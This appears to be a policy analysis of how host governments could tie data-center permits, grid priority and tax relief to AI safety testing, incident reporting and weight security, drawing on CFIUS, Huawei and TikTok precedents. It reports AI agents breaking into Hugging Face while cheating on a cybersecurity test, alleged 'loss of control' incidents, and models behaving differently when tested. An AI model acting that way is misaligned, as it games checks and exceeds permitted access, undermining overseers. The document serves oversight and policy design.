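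If the government adopts the draft, several of the Covenant's voluntary tests would become criteria for assessing large projects in England. Legal 500 names credible grid commitments, effects on electricity prices and the 1.3 efficiency standard. An inspector examining the 300 MW campus would have to consider these criteria even if the company had never sought strategic status. Councils could also consider the statement in ordinary planning decisions.

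Even so, under the draft's presumption of consent, harms that remain after mitigation would block a project only in exceptional circumstances. The criteria may therefore influence a data center's design more often than they stop it from being built. A model-testing criterion would also face the objection raised against a similar planning condition, that it serves no planning purpose, so grid priority is a more promising place for it.

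### Adding model testing as a sixth test

Ministers could add a sixth test by revising the Covenant, since the government has said it will keep reviewing and updating the tests. The new test could allow a frontier model to run at a strategic site only while its developer has a testing agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

But the reward depends on statute. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains that the government will use section 18 of the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 to designate plans that identify strategic projects, and section 14 to change the rules for connecting them. English courts require ministers to use a statutory power for the purposes Parliament intended. A company that lost capacity to a favored rival could argue that access to AI models has nothing to do with electricity connections. The government could reply that it has to choose between data centers somehow,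 and that a site running tested models is worth more to the country. That reply seems stronger than the equivalent argument in planning law, because "strategic" is broader than a planning purpose, but a court might disagree.

The applicant also often cannot make the promise itself, because it is not the frontier developer and may not yet have one as a tenant. Ofgem has proposed queue rules that could help, by requiring a data center to show at a set stage that it has a credible end user or will run the site itself. The government could give priority provisionally, then confirm it once the end user has signed with the institute.

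An operator could avoid the problem by renting only to customers that do not train or run frontier models. It would meet the sixth test and get its connection, but the institute would not gain access to any model. The government could prevent this by reserving some capacity for sites with a frontier developer as a tenant, though this would give those developers an advantage over everyone else in the queue.

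A company that declined the test would keep its planning permission and its ordinary place in the queue. Its loss would depend on how much longer it had to wait for power. If it could have connected in 2029 with priority but had to wait until 2034 without it, the delay would reduce the project's value by almost a third at the 8 percent discount rate. A company would lose less if it could generate its own power or connect sooner in another country, and nothing if it had a secure early connection.

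Waiting may also become more expensive. Ofgem has proposed a Data Centre Commitment Fee, a refundable security of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for projects above 40 MW. For the 300 MW campus, the company would have to put up about £71 million to £214 million when it accepts a connection offer and leave it in place until power arrives. A company that declined priority would have that money tied up for longer.

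The government has its own reasons to compromise. It estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, equivalent to 20 campuses of 300 MW, while all the data centers in the country today have about 2 GW. If ministers turned away too many developers over testing requirements, they would miss their target.

### Withdrawing the reward after connection

Once the campus has power, the company has received the full benefit of its place in the queue, and the government cannot give the lost years back to the projects that waited. Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres* explains that the proposed commitment fee also ends when the connection goes live, because the company gets its security back. But the testing agreement only starts to matter then, when the developer can first run models on the site.

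Disconnecting the campus would be the most severe response, but it would also hurt other customers, possibly including the public services the Covenant is supposed to protect. Lenders would object earlier, because they rely on the grid connection when they finance a project. If the government could cancel the connection over a dispute about a tenant's model, lenders would charge more or refuse to lend.

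Connecting the site in stages would be more practical. The government plans to reserve capacity for individual strategic projects that are not yet ready to join the queue. The government could connect 100 MW first and hold the other 200 MW until the developer had given the institute the agreed access. A developer that broke the agreement would keep its first halls but could not expand. This would work only until the last stage was connected, and only if the developer wanted the extra capacity.

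The government could also keep part of the security after connection and return it over several years. Even the full £214 million would be less than 1 percent of the $30 billion campus's cost at recent exchange rates, so a developer with a valuable model to release might accept the loss.

A connection agreement can also contain duties that continue while the site operates. Mondaq's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines And Network Connection Consultation Paper* describes a New South Wales proposal to make data centers cut demand by 25 percent for up to two hours when the grid is under stress. A network company can check that duty by reading a meter, but it could not tell whether a developer had given testers proper access. The institute would therefore have to certify any breach of an access condition.

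### Tax relief and special zones

Tax relief is easier to withdraw because companies can claim it repeatedly. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, published conditions for exempting their equipment from sales tax. Under the standard terms, a company had to sign an agreement with the state's development agency, invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. Both operators and tenants could qualify. The terms did not cover AI safety, but a host state could add a testing agreement to similar conditions.

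Such an exemption would suit a safety condition because it benefits whichever company buys the chips, and that company is closer to the models than the landowner is. Companies also replace these chips every few years, so the state could refuse relief on the next purchase if the developer had stopped cooperating with testers. At an illustrative tax rate of 6 percent, relief on $5 billion of replacement chips would be worth $300 million.

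According to Clark and colleagues, sites in Britain's AI Growth Zones will get faster grid connections, which are a one-time reward, and lower energy bills, which are a continuing one. They describe five areas that can support data centers of more than 500 MW. Local councils keep all the extra business rates, a tax on commercial property, from new developments in the zones, according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. This gives councils a reason to welcome data centers, but it isn't a benefit to the companies that the government could later withdraw.

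The government could, however, end the energy discount for one campus without affecting its grid connection. A 300 MW site running at full power all year uses about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, so each £10 off the price per megawatt-hour would save it about £26 million a year. That is much less than the value of connecting several years early. The discount would have to be much larger for its loss to be a serious threat, and the government would have to pay for it every year the developer complied.

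## What a safety condition would have to say

Before a host can withdraw a permit or a reward, it has to show that the company broke its promise. If the developer at the 300 MW campus has only agreed to "cooperate with safety testing", it can answer a few emails and claim it cooperated. An enforceable duty needs a trigger, a responsible company, required evidence, a deadline and a remedy. For testing, the host also has to decide how much access to require.

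### Four kinds of testing access

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model through its public interface. An institute with only this access can check whether the model's safeguards stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. But it can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from a safeguard that a skilled attacker could bypass or from the model's lack of knowledge, and it learns about problems after the public has the model. A host doesn't need to negotiate for public access, so a condition that only requires "access to the model" might gain the host nothing.

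Early access lets testers examine a model before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch if testing reveals dangerous capabilities. Testers may also get checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, and versions with the safeguards switched off. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

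Testing only the final version of a model can miss problems that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing is not enough. A model can do harm while the developer uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this. But it has a strong example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This happened well before there was a final version to examine.

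Access to internal records reveals some of what model tests miss. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A year later it compared the public and private versions of another Anthropic report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version understated how much AI development was speeding up. Model tests could not have shown this, because it concerned the pace of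 the company's research.

Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A host condition therefore needs separate terms for what the institute may see and what it may publish.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. They can follow a training run, question the people responsible and pursue problems nobody had thought to list. This is the most revealing kind of access and the hardest for a host to obtain, because the work usually happens at the developer's headquarters in another country.

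### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Both commitments were voluntary.

The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

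Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, also raised doubts about independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

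In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six people received company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's approval before they publish.

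OpenAI announced its own program with four outside groups on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception. METR will study monitoring and alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

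Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet the promise.

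This experience suggests that a host should write down exactly which records, staff and model versions its testers can reach, because "employee-like access" meant different things at the two companies within ten weeks. A host of one 300 MW campus is unlikely to be able to place its own testers at the developer's headquarters, but it could ask for the reports that embedded evaluators already produce, including the parts withheld from the public. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee similarly suggested that developers training offshore could meet access requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

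The condition would also have to set duties for testers. Reuters reported that the companies fear testers will take secrets to rivals, and that they have discussed having employees watch the testers at work. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An institute that holds unreleased models or confidential records would be a more attractive target.

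### Which incidents to report, and how fast

A host that asks only about harm from released products will not hear about events like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents were running inside OpenAI. ITPro reported that later admissions included an intrusion into an Australian government website. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The court has not ruled on that claim.

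A workable definition lists events and applies at every stage, from the first training run to public use. For the 300 MW campus, an incident would be any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or copies them, without permission.
- A model acts on a computer outside the environment its developer assigned to it, or obtains access that nobody gave it.
- A model disables monitoring or hides its actions from it, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior.
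- A model contributes to a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The developer would submit a quarterly summary of attempts that its safeguards blocked. If one company can have dozens of serious incidents, it probably has many more blocked attempts, and a separate report on each attempt would overwhelm a small institute.

Developers already face three sets of reporting deadlines. The European Union sets its deadlines in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. California and New York set theirs by statute.

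| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code supporting a law in force | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
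| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. The EU code gives a developer five days to report a theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's law counts such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. But it also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so some internal events are reportable before they injure anyone. The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

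Fifteen days is too long for a host country to wait for news that model weights have been stolen from a campus on its soil. By then, logs may have expired and the thieves could have copied the weights many times. The host could require a short notice within 24 hours, which would match the early warning that EU cybersecurity law already requires from data center operators. The full report could follow after 15 days, and a developer could reuse much of what it sends to the EU or California.

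The reporting period also needs a clear start. If it starts only when the developer discovers an incident, a developer that seldom reads its logs will have to report less often. The host could start the period when the developer learns of the incident or when the developer's monitoring raises an alert, whichever comes first. Poor monitoring would still reduce how often a developer has to report, so the institute would need to examine the monitoring as part of its tests.

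Developers might also hide incidents if every report brought a fine. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must report about possible unauthorized activity, while still letting them investigate independently and penalize what they found. A host condition could follow the same principle and punish late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves.

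### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional criminals making opportunistic attacks. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

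Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company then met SL3, and that companies might need help from intelligence services at the highest security levels. That judgment is more than two years old, so a host would need a current audit before choosing a level.

A campus operator can provide only part of this protection. It controls the fences, guards and locks, decides which technicians may enter the halls, checks equipment for tampering and destroys old storage drives. The developer controls the accounts that can open the weights, the software that handles them, the vetting of its researchers and the number of copies it keeps elsewhere. Guards in the host country cannot stop someone in California from opening the files with a researcher's stolen password.

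Some measures require both companies to act. For example, the operator or hyperscaler can cap outgoing data on the network, but the developer has to design its service to work within the cap. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and its cluster can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the weights over that link, which gives security staff time to notice. Such a cap is easier to apply to a training cluster, which has little need to send data out, than to machines that serve customers all day.

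The host can require SL3 for the site and for every system that can reach the weights stored there, but it can't verify security across the developer's whole company this way. A thief could take another copy from a weaker site in a different country. The audit should therefore at least record where other copies are and what level the developer claims for each.

### A specimen condition for the 300 MW campus

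The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any existing law. It assumes the host has passed a licensing statute whose purposes include model safety. With small changes, it could also go into a contract for grid priority, where the remedies would be loss of reserved capacity or of a deposit.

1. A "covered model" is a model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, wherever the training took place. The total includes the training of any earlier model on which the developer built it.
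2. The operator must not let anyone train or run a covered model on the site unless the model's developer holds an access certificate. The AI safety institute must issue the certificate within 10 working days after the developer signs an agreement to perform the duties in the schedule.
3. The developer must perform those duties for every covered model that it trains on the site, even in part, and for every covered model that it or anyone else runs there with its permission.
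4. The operator must put this term in every contract for computing capacity on the site: "The customer will not train or run a covered model on the site unless the model's developer holds an access certificate. The customer will include this term in any contract that passes the capacity on. The institute may enforce this term directly. If the institute suspends a certificate, the operator may stop the affected models without owing the customer compensation."
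5. An operator that includes this term, and acts on a suspension notice within 24 hours, is not liable for a developer's breach.
6. The institute must protect weights and records at least as well as the developer does. It may publish its conclusions but not trade secrets, and it must disclose where it has left out evidence.
7. The institute may suspend a certificate for up to 14 days. A longer suspension requires a court order.
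8. Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to a model whose weights anyone can lawfully download. Whoever runs such a model on the site must report incidents that happen there.

| Schedule | Testing | Incident reports | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer plans to release a covered model or put it into general use inside the company | The developer learns of an incident, or its monitoring raises an alert about one | The weights of a covered model are due to arrive on the site |
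| Responsible company | Developer | Developer; the operator also reports break-ins at the site | Operator for buildings and the site network; developer for accounts, staff and software |
| Evidence | The planned version, a version without safeguards, internal test results and any embedded evaluators' reports | A short notice, then a full account with the relevant logs | An independent audit against SL3, including a simulated attack |
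| Deadline | 30 days before the release or internal use | 24 hours for the notice, 15 days for the full account | Before the weights arrive, then every year |
| Remedy | The model may not run on the site until 30 days after the institute gets full access | A fine for late or missing reports; suspension after repeated failures | 30 days to fix a fault, then removal of the weights from the site |

The third sentence of clause 4, the flow-down clause, matters most because in many legal systems only the parties to a contract can enforce it. English law has let contracts give outsiders that right since 1999. Without that right, the institute would have to ask the operator to sue its own customer. The access agreement in clause 2 adds a direct promise from the developer to the institute.

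The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP follows what Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, which governments expected to raise over time. If the campus holds 150,000 chips and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. A host would need a way to update the figure, or clause 1 would eventually cover many models no longer near the frontier.

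The testing trigger includes internal use because a model can cause harm before release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had already suggested that developers inform authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold and again before deployment. Thirty days should be enough to test for dangerous capabilities, but it is less than the six weeks that Transluce has for one set of internal evaluations. An institute with few staff would have to choose its questions carefully.

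The specimen gives the institute access, but no power to approve or reject a release. Belfield discusses such "release gates" as a later stage of regulation. A host could add one, but it would only keep the model off the campus. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic wants a stronger remedy, in which governments could ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. The company opposes mandatory "kill switches" for whole models and prefers targeted measures such as disabling one agent. The limit on suspension in clause 7 follows Anthropic's preference for courts, but the company was writing about California law and has not endorsed anything like this condition.

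### Trying the wording on three cases

Suppose the developer trains a model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and does a fifth of the work on the campus, or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A condition that counted only local training would not cover the model, and the developer could avoid the duty by moving some of the work elsewhere. Clause 1 counts all the training compute, wherever it is used, so the developer must give the institute access and report incidents involving the model even if they happen in Texas. The developer would probably object that the host is regulating work done abroad. The host's best answer is that the developer agreed to these duties in return for using the site.

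The specimen clause still doesn't cover a new model that never runs on the campus, even if the campus helped to create it. For example, the developer could use the campus to run an older model that writes training data for the new one. A broader clause could cover any model that benefited from work on the campus, but that might include almost everything the developer makes, and neither company could be sure where the duty ended.

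In the second case, the developer trains the model in Texas and copies it to the campus to serve customers. Clause 2 applies as soon as the model is due to run there. If the developer has planned ahead, the institute gets its 30 days before the release. If the developer has already released the model elsewhere, testing before release is no longer possible, and the remedy in the schedule delays the local launch until 30 days after the institute gets full access. The developer can serve the region from another country in the meantime. The delay will mean slower responses and idle machines, but that may not be enough to make the developer postpone a worldwide release so that the institute can test first.

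If a hyperscaler offers the model through its own cloud service, the developer may have no contract for space on the campus. The flow-down clause therefore requires a certificate from the model's developer, whoever the customer is. The hyperscaler must get the developer to sign it or leave the model out of its local service. Neither company can easily vouch for what a customer loads onto rented machines, so this part of the condition depends on technical monitoring.

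In the third case, the developer leaves in 2031 and a rival takes over its halls. The permit still binds the operator, so the rival needs its own certificate before it brings in a covered model. If the rival refuses to get one, the operator can rent the space for other work, and the institute loses its access to frontier models at the campus. The flow-down clause also covers a company that sublets the halls, since each customer must pass the term on.

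A departing developer is harder to deal with, because the host can no longer suspend anything it uses on the campus. Investigators may discover in 2032, after it has left, that someone copied its weights while they were there. The access agreement should therefore extend the reporting duty for perhaps three years after the developer leaves, and require it to preserve its logs for as long. The host could hold a deposit until that period ends. If the developer has no other business in the country, the deposit may be the only thing it would lose by staying silent.

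## Security agreements and inspection regimes that could serve as models

A written condition helps the host only if someone can check whether the company complies and respond if it doesn't. Governments have tried such arrangements before with foreign investors and foreign technology. The United States signs security agreements with foreign buyers of American companies and has put controls on TikTok. Britain relied on a center that examined equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. During the Cold War, Washington let American firms sell some supercomputers abroad on condition that someone monitored how customers used them.

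None of these arrangements dealt with AI safety, and how much of each would work at the 300 MW campus depends on four conditions. Inspectors need a fixed object to examine, because findings about something that changes every week soon go out of date. They also need the skills to examine it and independence from the company. The government must be able to make a credible threat to end the deal, or the company can ignore the inspectors' findings.

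### Mitigation agreements in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, known as CFIUS, brings together the Treasury and other departments to judge whether foreign investments threaten national security. The United States is the host in these cases. CFIUS describes the process in its annual report for 2025:

1. **Filing.** Companies usually notify CFIUS voluntarily, although some deals require a filing. CFIUS can also open a review itself.
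2. **Risk finding.** Officials have 45 days to review a full notice and can take up to 45 more to investigate. They may seek security terms only if their analysis of the deal's risks justifies them.
3. **Negotiation.** The companies can accept the terms, withdraw to consider them, or abandon the deal. If no terms would resolve the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.
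4. **Appointments.** The agreement may require a security officer or director whom the government approves. It may also require a third-party monitor, an outside firm that tracks compliance and usually gets its fee from the company. CFIUS can require monitors and auditors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.
5. **Monitoring.** The Treasury and at least one other agency receive regular reports, visit sites and commission or review audits. The company must report its own suspected violations.
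6. **Enforcement.** CFIUS can fine the company, agree a repair plan with it, ask a court for an order, or reopen its review of the deal.

Officials have a strong bargaining position because companies negotiate while the government can still stop their deal. Of the notices filed in 2025, companies withdrew 61, mostly because CFIUS had found a risk and they wanted time to consider its terms. They refiled 51 and abandoned the other ten deals, seven because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or the companies rejected the terms it offered, and three for commercial reasons.

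CFIUS cleared 15 of the notices from 2025, about 7 percent, with mitigation agreements. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at about 15 percent for 2023 and 8 percent for 2024. The Trump administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from countries it considers adversaries, but Dechert notes that the decline began earlier and that the figures don't prove a link. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns against reading the decline as a sign of weaker reviews, because some risks are too fundamental or too hard to monitor for an agreement to address. Before signing an agreement that relies on model tests, a host should likewise consider whether its officials could tell if the developer broke the terms.

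Monitoring takes a lot of staff. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits that year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost six years to visit the parties to each agreement once. The law firm Wiley Rein reports 79 visits in 2024. Gaps in government funding, which paused the deadlines for CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in 2025, may explain part of the drop. A host with one campus would have far fewer sites to visit, but also fewer experienced inspectors.

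### The T-Mobile penalty

T-Mobile, an American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 to get its merger with Sprint cleared. CFIUS later found that, between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. The late reports delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit the harm. T-Mobile paid a $60 million penalty.

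T-Mobile described the incidents as minor. According to Total Telecom, it said that information from a few law enforcement requests had gone to the wrong agency because of technical problems during the merger, and that the information never left the law enforcement community. CFIUS nevertheless concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the fine was the largest in CFIUS's history and that the committee broke with its usual practice by naming the company. But $60 million was about 0.2 percent of the merger's announced value of $26 billion, and the public learned of the penalty in August 2024, more than three years after the last violation. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, so the host would need a faster remedy, such as the short suspension in the specimen condition.

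A company can also disable its own monitoring. In 2024, CFIUS penalized a company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the security director post vacant and the board's security committee unable to work. A host could guard against this by making permission to operate conditional on having a monitor in place, so that the developer's covered models would have to stop running on the site if the post stayed empty for more than a few days.

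CFIUS can also demand remedies beyond financial penalties. In another 2024 case, companies that had failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary agreed to pay an $18 million penalty, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its stake in the subsidiary.

CFIUS agreements often cover things that change slowly enough to inspect, such as the location of data, the separation of computer networks and the list of people allowed into a building. The campus's security duties are similar, so a host could copy much of the method. Model testing is harder because a compliance officer can confirm that the developer delivered a model without safeguards, but cannot judge whether the model has a dangerous capability that the tests missed. The host would need its AI safety institute for that, working alongside the security inspectors.

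### Britain's Huawei center

Huawei became a major supplier to British phone networks after winning work on a large BT upgrade in the mid-2000s. To manage the security risks, the government and Huawei agreed on arrangements in 2010 that included the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* explains that Huawei owned the center and paid for all of it. The staff worked for Huawei but needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

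The British state controlled much of what the center's independence depended on. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work and led the appointment of senior staff. An oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official began work in 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government and the phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the center.

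The center's engineers examined individual products and whole network designs, using source code that Huawei supplied. In 2018 the center had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. Recruitment was difficult because candidates needed rare technical skills and a security clearance, which typically took six months to obtain.

The board's conclusions became less favorable as the engineers learned more. In 2015 it found that the center had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated this finding, but in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) the board could give only "limited assurance". Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had raised the year before, and the center had reported several hundred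 vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

The engineers could not be sure that the source code they inspected matched the software running in British networks. Network equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable program built from source code. To confirm the match, the engineers had to build a binary from the source code and show that it was equivalent to the one Huawei had delivered. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that they could not do this on any useful scale.

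An AI safety institute would have a similar problem, because the developer could give it one version of a model to test and run another on the campus. A digital fingerprint could show whether the two versions have identical weights. But a model's behavior also depends on its instructions, its safeguards and the tools it can use, all of which the developer can alter without changing the weights. The institute would need records of the whole system and would have to test again after important changes.

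### Why finding the defects did not get them fixed

The center's job was to find weaknesses and report them. The phone companies were supposed to use its reports to manage their own risks, and the oversight board advised the National Security Adviser. Neither the center nor the board had legal power to make Huawei repair its products. The board asked Huawei for a plan to fix the engineering problems in one important mobile network product, but the NCSC and the phone companies found the plan unacceptable. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering worldwide, but the board's remit did not include formal oversight of that program.

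The NCSC believed it could direct Huawei on repairs to installed equipment "in extremis", but warned that this would be difficult and unsustainable. Some repairs required new hardware, and Britain could not simply switch off equipment that was already carrying phone and internet traffic. Britain knew the defects well, but acting on that knowledge would have disrupted its own networks.

Inspection did more to fix individual faults in Huawei's products than to improve the engineering methods that produced them. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the center reported in 2020. Huawei and the phone companies had also updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that used an outdated operating system. By then, Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose source code the center could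 match to the delivered software. But the board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

The NCSC argued in 2019 that finding defects in Huawei's products showed the system was working, because Britain understood the defects well enough to manage them. This is a reasonable defense of inspection as a source of information, but a less convincing defense of the wider arrangement, since Huawei could keep selling products with serious defects while the inspections continued.

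In July 2020, after new US trade restrictions had made Huawei's future products harder to assess, the British government decided that phone companies must remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. Parliament then passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which ministers used in 2022 to make the removal a legal duty. The suspension power in the specimen condition would work in a similar way, giving the developer a strong reason to fix a defective model without forcing it to.

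The audits found smaller weaknesses that could matter more at a developer with something to hide. Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine hardware items the center requested in 2020. The letter authorizing the center's head to manage its money and staff expired that December before Huawei had issued a new one. The auditors still found the center independent, and the board said the late deliveries had done no harm. A host could avoid such dependence on the developer by charging it a fee and letting the institute hire and pay the inspectors.

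### TikTok from draft agreement to joint venture

US officials worried that the Chinese government could use TikTok, through ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In 2022 ByteDance offered CFIUS a draft mitigation agreement, which TikTok called Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would control US user data. Oracle, a US cloud company, would store the data and inspect the source code, and the government could order TikTok to shut down temporarily in the United States.

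The government rejected ByteDance's proposed security agreement. According to the federal appeals court in Washington in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), officials did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that they could detect violations. The Justice Department put the source code at about 2 billion lines and said that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. ByteDance would have rewritten much of it by then. ByteDance and TikTok argued that the agreement would have met the government's concerns with less damage to free speech, but the court deferred to the officials' judgment.

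In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump chose not to enforce it while his administration pursued a deal. In September 2025, Fortune's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025) reported that Oracle would lead oversight of the app's algorithm and security, although the partners had not settled the final details.

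The new arrangement took effect in January 2026. Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了 規制対応で統治枠組み再構築、CapCutなども対象* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15 percent of a joint venture, while ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Oracle's US cloud holds American users' data. According to Silver Lake, the venture will retrain and test the recommendation algorithm on US data and review source code continuously with Oracle's help. Outside cybersecurity specialists will audit and certify its data protection program.

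Much of the 2022 design therefore survived, and the main change was in ownership. Some of the leadership also came from TikTok. The venture's chief executive previously ran operations and trust and safety there, and its security chief worked in the US data unit that TikTok set up under ByteDance. Their experience helps them understand the system, but it makes them less independent than outside inspectors. Oracle has a clearer conflict of interest, since it helps review the code of a company that it partly owns and that uses its cloud.

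Outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, point out that ByteDance seems to have kept the underlying algorithm and licensed it to the venture. The license might forbid certain changes, and retraining on American data might not remove a bias already in the algorithm. They want the venture to publish the license terms and let independent researchers test the app. CNA's *US senator presses TikTok US joint venture and Oracle on user data* reported in May that Senator Ed Markey had asked Oracle for the terms of its source-code review.

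In August 2026 the White House nonetheless lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, after the Justice Department concluded that the ban no longer covered the app. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) attributes this to the transfer of ownership to American investors. The public still has no inspection results showing whether the code and the algorithm are safe.

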